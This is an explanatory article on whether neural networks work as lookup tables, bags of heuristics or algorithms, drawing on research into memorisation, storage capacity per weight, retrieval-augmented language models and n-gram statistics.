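# Lookup-table and bag-of-heuristics explanations of neural network performance

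## What does it mean to call a neural network a lookup table or a bag of heuristics?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody specifies how the network should do its task, and the trained weights come with no explanation of how it does it. Anyone who wants to say why the network does well has to come up with a description of how it works.

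Calling a neural network a lookup table means claiming that it has memorised its training data in compressed form and answers new questions by blending stored answers. Calling it a bag of heuristics means claiming that it applies many simple local rules, or heuristics, with no general method behind them. Both descriptions are deflationary, and others hold instead that training finds real algorithms. People argue over these views as rivals, but the terms are loose enough that one network can fit several of them. Even two people who agree about how a network works inside may still be explaining different facts about it.

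Many of the networks in dispute are language models, which predict the next token in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word or a number. Given the text so far (the context), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten bits. The training loss is the average over the training data, and the test loss is the average over held-out data, which comes from the same source but was not used in training. The network processes its input in layers, and each layer encodes the input as a list of numbers called a representation.

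### Four descriptions of a network that adds

Suppose we train a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, using 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. It gets all 3,000 right. The pair 47 and 38 is among the 7,000 it wasn't trained on.

A literal lookup table is a list of 3,000 rows, each holding a pair and its sum. The machine answers by finding the row that matches the input exactly. It has no row for 47 + 38, so it outputs a blank or a guess, and its accuracy on the held-out pairs should be no better than guessing. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an online essay that favours the algorithm view, describes a network at this stage, right on its training pairs and at chance on the rest. The essay infers from the network's failures that it "presumably" holds "something like a lookup table distributed across its parameters" (its weights).

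A compressed store with interpolation keeps fewer entries than the full list and can also answer for pairs it hasn't stored. Since 38 + 47 equals 47 + 38, it can drop one of the two rows without losing information. For a new pair, it combines the answers to similar stored pairs. For example, it can estimate 47 + 38 by averaging the answers to 46 + 38 = 84 and 48 + 38 = 86, which gives the correct answer, 85. But the result depends on how similarity is measured. The pairs 17 + 38 and 47 + 98 each differ from 47 + 38 by a single written digit, and their sums, 55 and 145, average 100. This description therefore implies nothing definite about unseen inputs unless it specifies the similarity measure.

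An early neural language model shows how much a learned measure of similarity can contribute. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) aimed for a model that, after training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", would give almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room". The model represented each word as a list of 30 to 100 numbers, learned in training so that words with similar roles would have similar lists, and its prediction was a smooth function of those lists. On a corpus of about 1.2 million words, the network reached a test perplexity of 265, while the best conventional model, built from tables of short word sequences, scored 348. (Perplexity is two raised to the power of the loss in bits; lower is better.) With word lists computed beforehand from co-occurrence counts and then frozen, the network scored 345.8, losing nearly all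 of its advantage. The model can fairly be called an interpolator, but the phrase "stored data plus interpolation" leaves out the learned measure of similarity that gave it that advantage.

A bag of heuristics is a set of rules that each respond to some inputs and make some outputs more likely. For 47 + 38, one rule might fire whenever the sum lies between 80 and 89 and raise the score of every number in that range. Another might fire when the final digits are 7 and 8 and raise the score of every number ending in 5. Neither rule alone gives the answer, but 85 is the only number whose score both rules raise. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, report rules of this kind in four language models released between 2021 and 2024. One example is how Llama3-8B, one of Meta's open models, calculates 226 − 68. One neuron (a single unit within a layer) was strongly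 active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each slightly raised the score of 158, the correct answer, and these small increases added up. The researchers conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

On this description, the model usually gets an unseen pair right because rules learned from other pairs cover it, but it makes errors in places that no arithmetical principle would predict. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had, on average, more heuristic neurons associated with them, but the total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

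*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the broadest current statement of the idea. It argues that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of neural network computation in general, and it defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as a Boolean, arithmetic or lookup function. The post leaves open the level of detail at which to look for heuristics, and it concedes that practically any computation breaks down into heuristics if the bag may be infinitely large. Even a literal lookup table is a bag with one heuristic per input, so the description is informative only if the rules are far fewer than the inputs they cover, or if some other restriction applies. The restriction the post chooses is that people must be able to understand the rules.

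An algorithm, finally, is one compact procedure that gives correct answers across a whole class of inputs. Column addition is a familiar example. To add 47 and 38, add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which gives 85. A network that had learned this procedure could solve 47 + 38 whether or not the sum appeared in its training data. A network can also use a different method. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a language model that represents numbers as positions on several circles and adds on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 2 gives 0, the circle with period 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle with period 10 gives 4, the remainder when 14 is divided by 10. Those three results fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, so the model also needs circles with longer periods to produce the answer. *Deep learning as program synthesis* makes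 the general claim that deep learning succeeds by "searching for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data".

These descriptions overlap. Column addition is an algorithm, but it relies on a memorised table of 100 digit sums. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes each step of a program as "a tiny lookup table" and attributes the program's power to composing the steps. Compressing the full table of 10,000 sums as far as possible leaves a procedure for adding, which is why the same essay can say that an algorithm compresses thousands of stored associations.

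The phrase "lookup table" sometimes refers to a small part inside a network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. One reader's review of the paper highlights "lookup table" features for addition, including one that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. In the toy task, such an entry covers 200 of the 10,000 pairs (counting both orders), most of them unseen. It is therefore a heuristic in the sense above, and finding one is not evidence that the network as a whole looks up its answers.

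### Why a literal table is too large

For two-digit addition a complete table is perfectly feasible. For language it isn't. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts of ten tokens is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷.

In a network with a trillion weights, each weight would have to hold about 10³⁵ rows of the table. Bengio and colleagues opened their paper with the same calculation for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000, which gives 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters even though ten words is a very short context.

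Most of these sequences are gibberish and need no row, but the rest still far outnumber the network's weights. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated in 1960 that English has on the order of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, or 10¹⁸ for each of the trillion weights.

A smaller table would hold only the contexts that occurred in training. Ten trillion tokens of text contain at most 10¹³ different ten-token contexts, and a computer can store that many. But the table would cover at most one in 10³⁴ of the possible contexts, and real test text often contains contexts that are not in it. In the later journal version of the language model paper, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) say the basic difficulty of the field is that a word sequence in the test data is likely to differ from every sequence seen in training.

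Conventional models at the time handled the gap by shortening the context. They kept tables of two or three consecutive words and, as Bengio and colleagues put it, "glued" these short pieces together to score longer sequences. These models were hard to beat, but they ignored everything further back in the text and treated "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols.

The size problem remains even though a network with enough neurons can provably approximate any continuous function, a result people sometimes use to explain why networks succeed. *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out that the constructions in the proof amount to a continuous version of a lookup table, and that for arbitrary functions the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. So a network that predicts new text well must exploit some regularity in the text. The three remaining descriptions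 differ over what form that regularity takes inside the network.

### Block's conversing machine

Philosophers discussed impossibly large lookup tables long before deep learning. In 1981, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that uses one to converse. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite because only finitely many strings can be typed in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and the process repeats until the hour ends. No judge could tell the machine from a person by its replies. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness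 in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Block was arguing against a behaviourist definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He concluded that the definition fails and that whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing behind it, a view he called psychologism. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they don't show that the man is good at chess.

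Block knew the table would be too large to build. He roughly estimated that an hour of talk would need some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. His point is therefore unaffected by the size argument, which does rule out a literal table as an account of any real network.

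Others have attacked it on different grounds. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply in defence of behaviourism, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that someone could produce the table by starting with a computational model of a human mind and applying automatic program transformations until only a table was left. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the original program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny the table whatever mental states one would grant the original.

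Block's example is useful whether or not his machine counts as intelligent. It shows that two machines can give the same output for every input and still work in completely different ways, as a full table of 10,000 sums and column addition do. Good test results alone therefore cannot show which description fits a network. The comparison with a trained network ends there, because Block's programmers supplied a suitable row for every possible input, while training data supplies rows only for the inputs that happened to occur. The network needs some other way to handle the rest.

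### Which performance needs explaining

Low training loss is the easiest thing to explain. In the toy task, a list of 3,000 rows explains it completely but explains nothing else. *Deep learning as program synthesis* illustrates this with networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). A table and an algorithm fit the training pairs equally well, but only the algorithm gets the held-out pairs right.

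Explaining low test loss also requires a reason why the network is right about the other 7,000 pairs. The network could be interpolating with a measure of similarity that suits the task, using a bag of heuristics with good coverage, or running an algorithm. All three might reach the same test loss.

They behave differently when the input distribution changes, meaning that inputs occur with different probabilities than in the training data. For example, if the adding network is given 612 + 254, a machine that copies the nearest stored answer can get no closer than 198, the sum of 99 and 99. A bag of heuristics might use a rule about digits to get the final 6 right but get the size of the number badly wrong. Column addition gives the correct answer, 866.

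Test loss is an average, so it can also hide poor predictions on rare inputs within a single distribution. If some kind of input turns up once in a million predictions and adds 20 bits to the network's loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.00002 bits. An account that explained the test loss to four decimal places could miss these failures entirely. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* acknowledges a similar limit to its own programme, which is that a full list of the heuristics at work on one input need not show how the model would act on a different one. The same holds for a whole test set, since the list would omit any rule that none of the test inputs triggers.

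## How much of their training data do networks store?

A network cannot hold a table of every possible context, but a record of its training data is far smaller, and it might hold some or all of that. A 2016 experiment showed that ordinary image classifiers can memorise the labels of an entire training set.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on standard collections of labelled photographs. One collection, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The researchers replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a cat was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat". Then they trained the networks with the same settings they had used for the original labels. Nothing in an image now predicted its label, so a network could get the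 training set right only by storing each label individually.

A network with about 1.65 million weights learned the random labels of all 50,000 training images. On test images it scored 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also scored 100% on the training images, but it scored 86% to 89% on test images, depending on the training settings. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted labels attached to images of pure noise, and did so faster than with photographs.

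A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels contain only about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. To fit them, the network had to tell the images apart but didn't have to store the images themselves.

The result mattered because learning theory had explained low test error by limited capacity, on the grounds that a model too simple to fit arbitrary labels is unlikely to fit the true ones by accident. These networks could fit arbitrary labels and still did well on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as the central puzzle. Regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, doesn't resolve it, since test accuracy on CIFAR10 only fell from about 89% to 86% when Zhang and colleagues switched it off. The forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* defends a common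 conclusion, that networks favour simple functions among those that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that nobody had yet found a formal measure by which such networks count as simple.

The experiment shows that a network can reach perfect training accuracy by memorisation alone. It doesn't show that networks memorise when there is a pattern to learn, and 86% accuracy on unseen images is good evidence that the network trained on true labels had learned more than a lookup table of its training images. Even training on random labels can teach a network something more general. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on them first can help a network learn a later task on fresh images, although under some conditions it hurts.

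### Why memorising rare examples can lower test error

To find out what networks do with true labels, we need a way to tell a memorised label from an inferred one. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed comparing networks trained with and without the example in question:

memorisation of an example = P(correct on it, trained with it) − P(correct on it, trained without it).

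If 95 of 100 networks label a badly lit photograph of a heron correctly when it is in their training data, but only 15 of 100 do when it is left out, the photograph's score is the difference, 0.8. A randomly labelled CIFAR10 image would score about 0.9, since a network trained without it would match its label by chance one time in ten.

Feldman then argued that a learner may need to memorise to reach the lowest possible test error. Each class contains many subpopulations, such as a bird species seen from a particular angle. A few are common and many are rare, forming a long tail. In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all data, test sets will contain more of it, so memorising that one example reduces test error. If it is far rarer, memorising the example barely helps. A single example isn't enough to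 distinguish these cases, so the learner does best by memorising both, including useless outliers and some mislabelled images.

Failing to fit rare training examples can substantially increase test error. Feldman considered 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that doesn't fit them has a test error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. The calculation assumes that the learner cannot work out the label of a rare subpopulation from the other data. It also assumes that a correct answer on one example carries over to others from the same subpopulation, which is a local form of interpolation.

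Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on real images. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken far too many training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for a random set of the same size.

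The memorised images were therefore only slightly more useful than average. The more specific prediction also held on a small scale. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images, and for 1,298 of them it depended on just one. Memorised rare examples seem to account for only a few percentage points of test accuracy. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describes how far the theory applies to typical datasets as unclear. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

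### Prediction as compression

Counting memorised labels works well for image classifiers. For a language model, each of the trillions of training tokens is a label, so bits are a better unit. Memorisation can be measured in bits because a good predictor is also a good compressor, an old result of information theory.

The standard construction is arithmetic coding. A sender and a receiver each have a copy of the same network. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the network gives them. She keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part again for the token after it, and so on. If the network gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has a width of 1/64, and it takes about 6 bits to name a number inside it. The receiver runs the same network,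 sees which part the number falls into at each step and reads off the tokens. Those 6 bits are the sum of the three losses, 1 + 2 + 3. In general,

code length for *N* tokens ≈ *N* × *L* bits,

where *L* is the network's average loss in bits on those tokens. The conversion also works in reverse, because any compressor becomes a predictor if we give higher probability to the continuations it can encode more briefly.

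Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The compressed text was 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But decompressing it also requires the network, and including the weights, at two bytes each, brings the total to 14,008% of the original size.

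The code length does not show what form the compressed content takes, because it depends only on the probabilities that the network assigns to the tokens that occur. A network that used a full table of sums and one that used column addition would both code the answers in a list of sums in close to zero bits.

Some compression results are evidence against plain retrieval. Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to less than half their raw size, while the PNG image format compressed them to 58.5%. Delétang and colleagues think its training text is unlikely to have contained such images in encoded form. They attribute the result to the network's ability to pick up the regularities of a sequence while processing it. That ability could come from either a general procedure or many small rules.

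### Bits stored per weight

Compression gives a way to measure how much a network has kept of a particular text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare the trained network with a reference network that stands in for general knowledge of the source. Writing *p* for the probability each network gives to a passage, they in effect define

memorised bits = log₂ (*p*_trained / *p*_reference),

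or zero if the reference network does better. If the reference needs 200 bits to code a passage and the trained network needs 140, the trained network has memorised 60 bits of it. The authors motivate the subtraction with the question of what 2¹⁰⁰ is. A network that outputs all 31 digits may have seen them before or may be able to calculate them, and the output alone doesn't settle which. Whatever the reference network can also predict counts as generalisation.

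To measure capacity without generalisation, Morris and colleagues trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Because the sequences have no pattern, a model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits only by storing information about it. As the datasets grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights, about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

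The figure of 3.6 bits per weight does not hold for every network. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the published range as two to four bits, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of networks and got about 0.78. The amount stored also depends on training time. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which networks stored two bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times and one bit after 100 times.

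Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size. They trained tiny one-layer networks for a long time, with carefully tuned settings, on up to 49,920 made-up facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). The number of facts a network could hold grew exponentially with its width, meaning the length of its representations. However, they counted separately the table that gives each entity its own list of numbers, and in their setup that table grows with the number of facts. The total number of weights therefore grows too, so the result doesn't overturn a limit on how much each weight can store. In any case, a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits.

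Morris and colleagues then repeated the training on deduplicated web text. The networks memorised datasets small enough to fit within their capacity, and test loss got worse as the dataset approached that capacity. Once the data exceeded capacity, memorisation fell and test loss dropped quickly, a pattern called double descent. They tentatively suggest that a network with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them, and that this shared information also applies to new text. Their figures for web text probably understate memorisation, because the reference network was trained on the same passages and anything it had memorised was counted as generalisation.

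### What fits into eight billion weights

Llama3-8B, one of the models whose arithmetic Nikankin and colleagues examined, has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight it can hold

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes.

At about four bytes per token, the training text comes to

15 × 10¹² × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes,

which is some 17,000 times as much. A store could of course compress the text first. At the 8.3% that Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, 60 terabytes would shrink to about 5, still 1,400 times too much. (Morris and colleagues put the raw text at around 7 terabytes, or half a byte per token, which looks too low. Their figure wouldn't change the conclusion either.)

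The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from networks at least 400 times smaller than Llama3-8B, so it may not hold at that size. But even if every weight used all of its 16 bits for storage, Llama3-8B would hold only 16 gigabytes, about 300 times less than the compressed text, so it cannot have stored most of its training data verbatim.

The network could still have stored a lot of text. If text is compressed to 8.3% of its original size, 3.6 gigabytes can hold about 11 billion tokens. That is under 0.1% of the training data, but it is also roughly 100,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. The actual capacity for stored text is smaller, because the same weights must hold everything else the network has learned. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge crowds out arbitrary facts, leaving capacity for them that is orders of magnitude below the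 number of weights. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that commercial language models reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book word for word when given its opening tokens, which is consistent with these limits.

Morris and colleagues tested average passages by giving their networks the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checking whether the networks continued them exactly. With very small training sets, the networks reproduced 100% of the sequences. With large ones, the rate fell to nearly the rate for sequences the networks had never seen, so the remaining successes were continuations that a good predictor could produce without having seen them. The removal of duplicates probably explains much of the contrast with Harry Potter, which must appear on the web in many copies and quotations. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling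 laws in transformers* reports that larger networks need fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, and that large ones can memorise it after one.

The capacity calculation rules out a complete verbatim copy of the training data, but not a lossy one. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* starts from the writer Ted Chiang's description of language models as a "blurry JPEG of the web". There is some evidence that networks keep such partial traces. Morris and colleagues used a network's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage had been in its training data. In some cases their guesses scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the network couldn't reproduce any passage exactly.

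A network can also save space by storing what many passages have in common. A rule of grammar or a fact about Paris needs to be stored only once to improve predictions in millions of places. Llama3-8B has a storage capacity of one bit for every 520 training tokens, so anything it stores that lowers its loss across the whole training set must apply to very many passages. This shared content could still be blurred examples, a bag of heuristics or algorithms.

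### From data points to features in a toy network

In very small networks, researchers can look at the stored content directly. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study from Anthropic, trained a network to squeeze a list of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each of the 10,000 positions stands for a feature, a property that an input may or may not have, and on average only about ten features are present in any input. For an input *x*, the network computes

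*h* = *Wx*, and then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are its weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two numbers in *h* are the coordinates of a point on a plane, so the whole representation can be drawn.

After training on a handful of examples, the network placed each example at its own corner of a regular polygon, so five examples made a pentagon. A plot of the feature directions showed only scatter, because the network was storing whole examples rather than individual features. After training on many thousands of examples, the network instead arranged five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignored the others. Those five features mean the same thing in any input, so what the network stored now applied to new inputs too, though it covered only a tiny part of each. For training sets between these sizes, neither the examples nor the features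 formed a clear shape, and test loss rose and then fell as the training set grew, another case of double descent.

Two outside researchers reproduced the overall pattern, though one of them, Adam Jermyn, found the transition at different dataset sizes and could not explain the discrepancy. He also tested whether networks switch to storing features because they run out of room for individual examples. If they did, a stronger penalty on large weights should make them switch earlier, but it didn't. Instead, networks began to store features once each had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, although this held less closely in networks with a larger *h*. This finding fits poorly with the suggestion by Morris and colleagues that a full memory forces a network to generalise. The two explanations are hard to separate in real text, because a larger dataset both fills the memory and repeats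 its patterns more often.

Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real models. But one of Jermyn's variations looks a lot like the Harry Potter case. He trained the network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to store features, but included one example five times. The network stored features at four corners of the pentagon and the repeated example at the fifth.

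## Can stored data plus interpolation explain performance on new inputs?

A network that has stored some of its training data still needs a way to handle inputs it hasn't stored. The simplest candidate is the nearest-neighbour rule, which keeps every training example, finds the one closest to the new input and copies its label. The rule is crude, but it works surprisingly well with enough data.

### How good copying can be

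In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that with unlimited data the nearest-neighbour rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible rule. The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) notes that the result needs some smoothness assumptions, which roughly mean that inputs close together have similar label probabilities.

With two classes, the argument is short. Suppose an input like the new one is a cat with probability *p* and otherwise a dog. With unlimited data, the nearest stored example sits in practically the same place, so its label is a second random draw with the same *p*. Copying fails when the two draws differ:

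nearest-neighbour error = 2*p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) = 2 × lowest possible error.

If similar inputs are labeled "cat" with probability 0.9, the best rule always answers "cat" and is wrong 10% of the time, while copying the label of the nearest stored example is wrong 18% of the time. If the labels contain no randomness, both error rates go to zero, so a store of examples with no general method could get practically every new input right.

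The rule also fits its training data perfectly, noise included, because each training input is its own nearest neighbour. Statisticians call any model that does this "interpolating", whatever it does between the stored points. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels interpolate in this sense and still predict well on new inputs.

A nearest-neighbor model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, without losing accuracy on new inputs. If an input is identical to a stored example, the model returns the stored label. Otherwise, it takes a vote among the 50 nearest stored examples. A new photograph is almost never identical to a stored one, so the exact-match rule affects only isolated points, and the model is as accurate on new photographs as the vote alone. The vote also keeps an occasional wrong label from deciding the prediction.

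The notebook reaches a similar conclusion for models that predict a number from noisy measurements. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and we take fresh measurements at the stored inputs. Every model that fits the old measurements exactly then has an expected squared error of 2σ², compared with σ² for the true curve. Since this error is the same for all of these models, any difference in quality must come from their predictions between the stored inputs.

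### Giving a language model a store

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that really does consult its training data. They took a trained network with 247 million weights and ran it once more over its training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At each position they saved the network's representation of the context (1,024 numbers) together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system looks up the 1,024 stored contexts with the closest representations and lets each vote for the word that followed it, with closer contexts counting for far more. It then mixes the vote with the network's own prediction:

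*p* = 0.25 × *p*_neighbours + 0.75 × *p*_network.

Test perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, or about 0.21 bits per token, with no change to the weights. The store helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. One test passage described a New Zealand rugby team and broke off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The network gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The store held a sentence about the team's captain and his "lasting impact on the development", and the neighbours retrieved from it gave "development" a probability of 0.998.

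Storing text for a network to look up can even help it more than training on that text. A network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59 on new articles (lower is better), and one trained on about 3 billion tokens scored 15.17. With a store made from the 3 billion tokens, the first network scored 13.73.

This is about the best evidence that stored data plus interpolation can explain test loss. But the similarity measure came from the network, and it mattered a great deal, as in Bengio and colleagues' early model. Mixing in a conventional table of short word sequences lowered perplexity by only about 0.2. The researchers also trained a copy of the network until it predicted every training token perfectly. Mixing in that copy lowered perplexity by just 0.1, while the neighbours lowered it by 1.9 on the same validation text. The researchers conjecture that memorising the data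 in the weights makes the network's representations worse. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) lists the perplexity of the neighbours alone as infinite, because they give zero probability to any word that followed none of the retrieved contexts.

So a store improves a network that already predicts well, but this doesn't show whether an ordinary network contains anything like a store. An explicit one would not fit, since *MLP Memory* (2025) puts the store for those 103 million tokens at nearly 500 gigabytes, even when the representations come from a small network.

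A network can hold a compressed imitation of the store. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce the neighbours' vote without consulting the store. On a sample of biology contexts from its training data, one imitation had the same most likely next token as the real store 87% of the time. For general text, the researchers built a store of 207 billion tokens and trained a network of 6.9 billion weights to imitate it. This imitation and an ordinary network of 410 million weights together averaged 37.34 across 17 benchmarks, slightly above the 37.24 averaged by an ordinary network of 12 billion weights.

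That comparison overstates how well the imitation works, because the imitation began as a fully trained network that scores 36.30 by itself and then received as much training again. A better control, run on specialist texts, gave an ordinary network the same extra training and used it in the same role. On biology tasks the control reached 13.0 and the imitation 23.2, though on legal tasks the scores were much closer, at 29.1 and 30.8. Given the start of a biology answer from the training text, the imitation reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, against 42.4% for the control. Neighbour lookup can therefore be compressed into a network's weights and still be useful, but these networks acquired it because the researchers trained them to imitate a store.

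Stores help much less with questions that require combining facts. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added stores to three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Perplexity fell on text similar to the store, and the models did slightly better at tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. On reasoning tasks, the models mostly did slightly worse. Most losses were under a percentage point, but Llama-2-7B's score on school maths problems dropped from 14.8% to 12.1% with a store of general text, and to 13.5% with a store of maths textbooks.

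The researchers then changed the search so that the neighbours always included the right answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two Wikipedia passages, one model's score rose from 25 to 50, so it still missed half the marks even with perfect retrieval. To answer one question, the model had to name an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. The search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1*, each of whom matched half the question. Picking the right one requires comparing two lists, which a weighted vote can't do.

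### How far do word sequences go?

Perhaps networks don't need a clever similarity measure for most of what they do. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often simple counts from the training data match the predictions of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. His 378 rules use up to seven recent tokens, and each rule keeps a given token, ignores it or lets any token stand in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words in the training data, and another counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog".

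Nguyen trained a network with 160 million weights on simple children's stories. For each token in 100 unseen stories, he picked the rule whose predictions came closest to the network's. That rule and the network gave the highest probability to the same next token in 78% or 79% of cases, depending on how he measured closeness. The figure was 68% for a larger network on Wikipedia.

These numbers support a table of word sequences less strongly than they seem to, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the network's answer and had 378 rules to try. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the network 56.7% of the time. Letting him choose the length of the match raised this to 65.6%, and the other kinds of rule accounted for the rest of the agreement. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, since it doesn't predict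 which rule will fit. If the network does behave like one of 378 rules at each token, most of the interesting computation is in choosing the rule.

Exact lookup without any choice of rule can also predict many tokens correctly. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 360 billion tokens of text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with their test set. Their system finds the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the index and predicts what came next there. It strongly favoured the correct next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a table limited to five-token sequences. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words and stock phrases but poor at recalling facts.

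A 47% hit rate is less impressive when the goal is to explain test loss, because exact lookup often gives the correct token zero probability, which makes the loss infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore computed perplexity only after mixing their lookup with a neural network. The mixture did much better than the network alone, so the lookup and the network must often be right about different tokens.

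In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the probabilities that language models give to words with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. That is the highest value among some 1,400 snapshots taken at different stages of training, so it doesn't describe a typical finished model.

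Explaining 98% of the variance in log-probabilities still leaves a lot unexplained, because most of that variance is the difference between common and rare words. If log-probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 5 bits, the unexplained 2% amounts to a typical discrepancy of √0.02 × 5 ≈ 0.7 bits per word. A gain of 0.2 bits is notable in this field, so the difference between a mediocre model and a good one could easily be smaller than that discrepancy.

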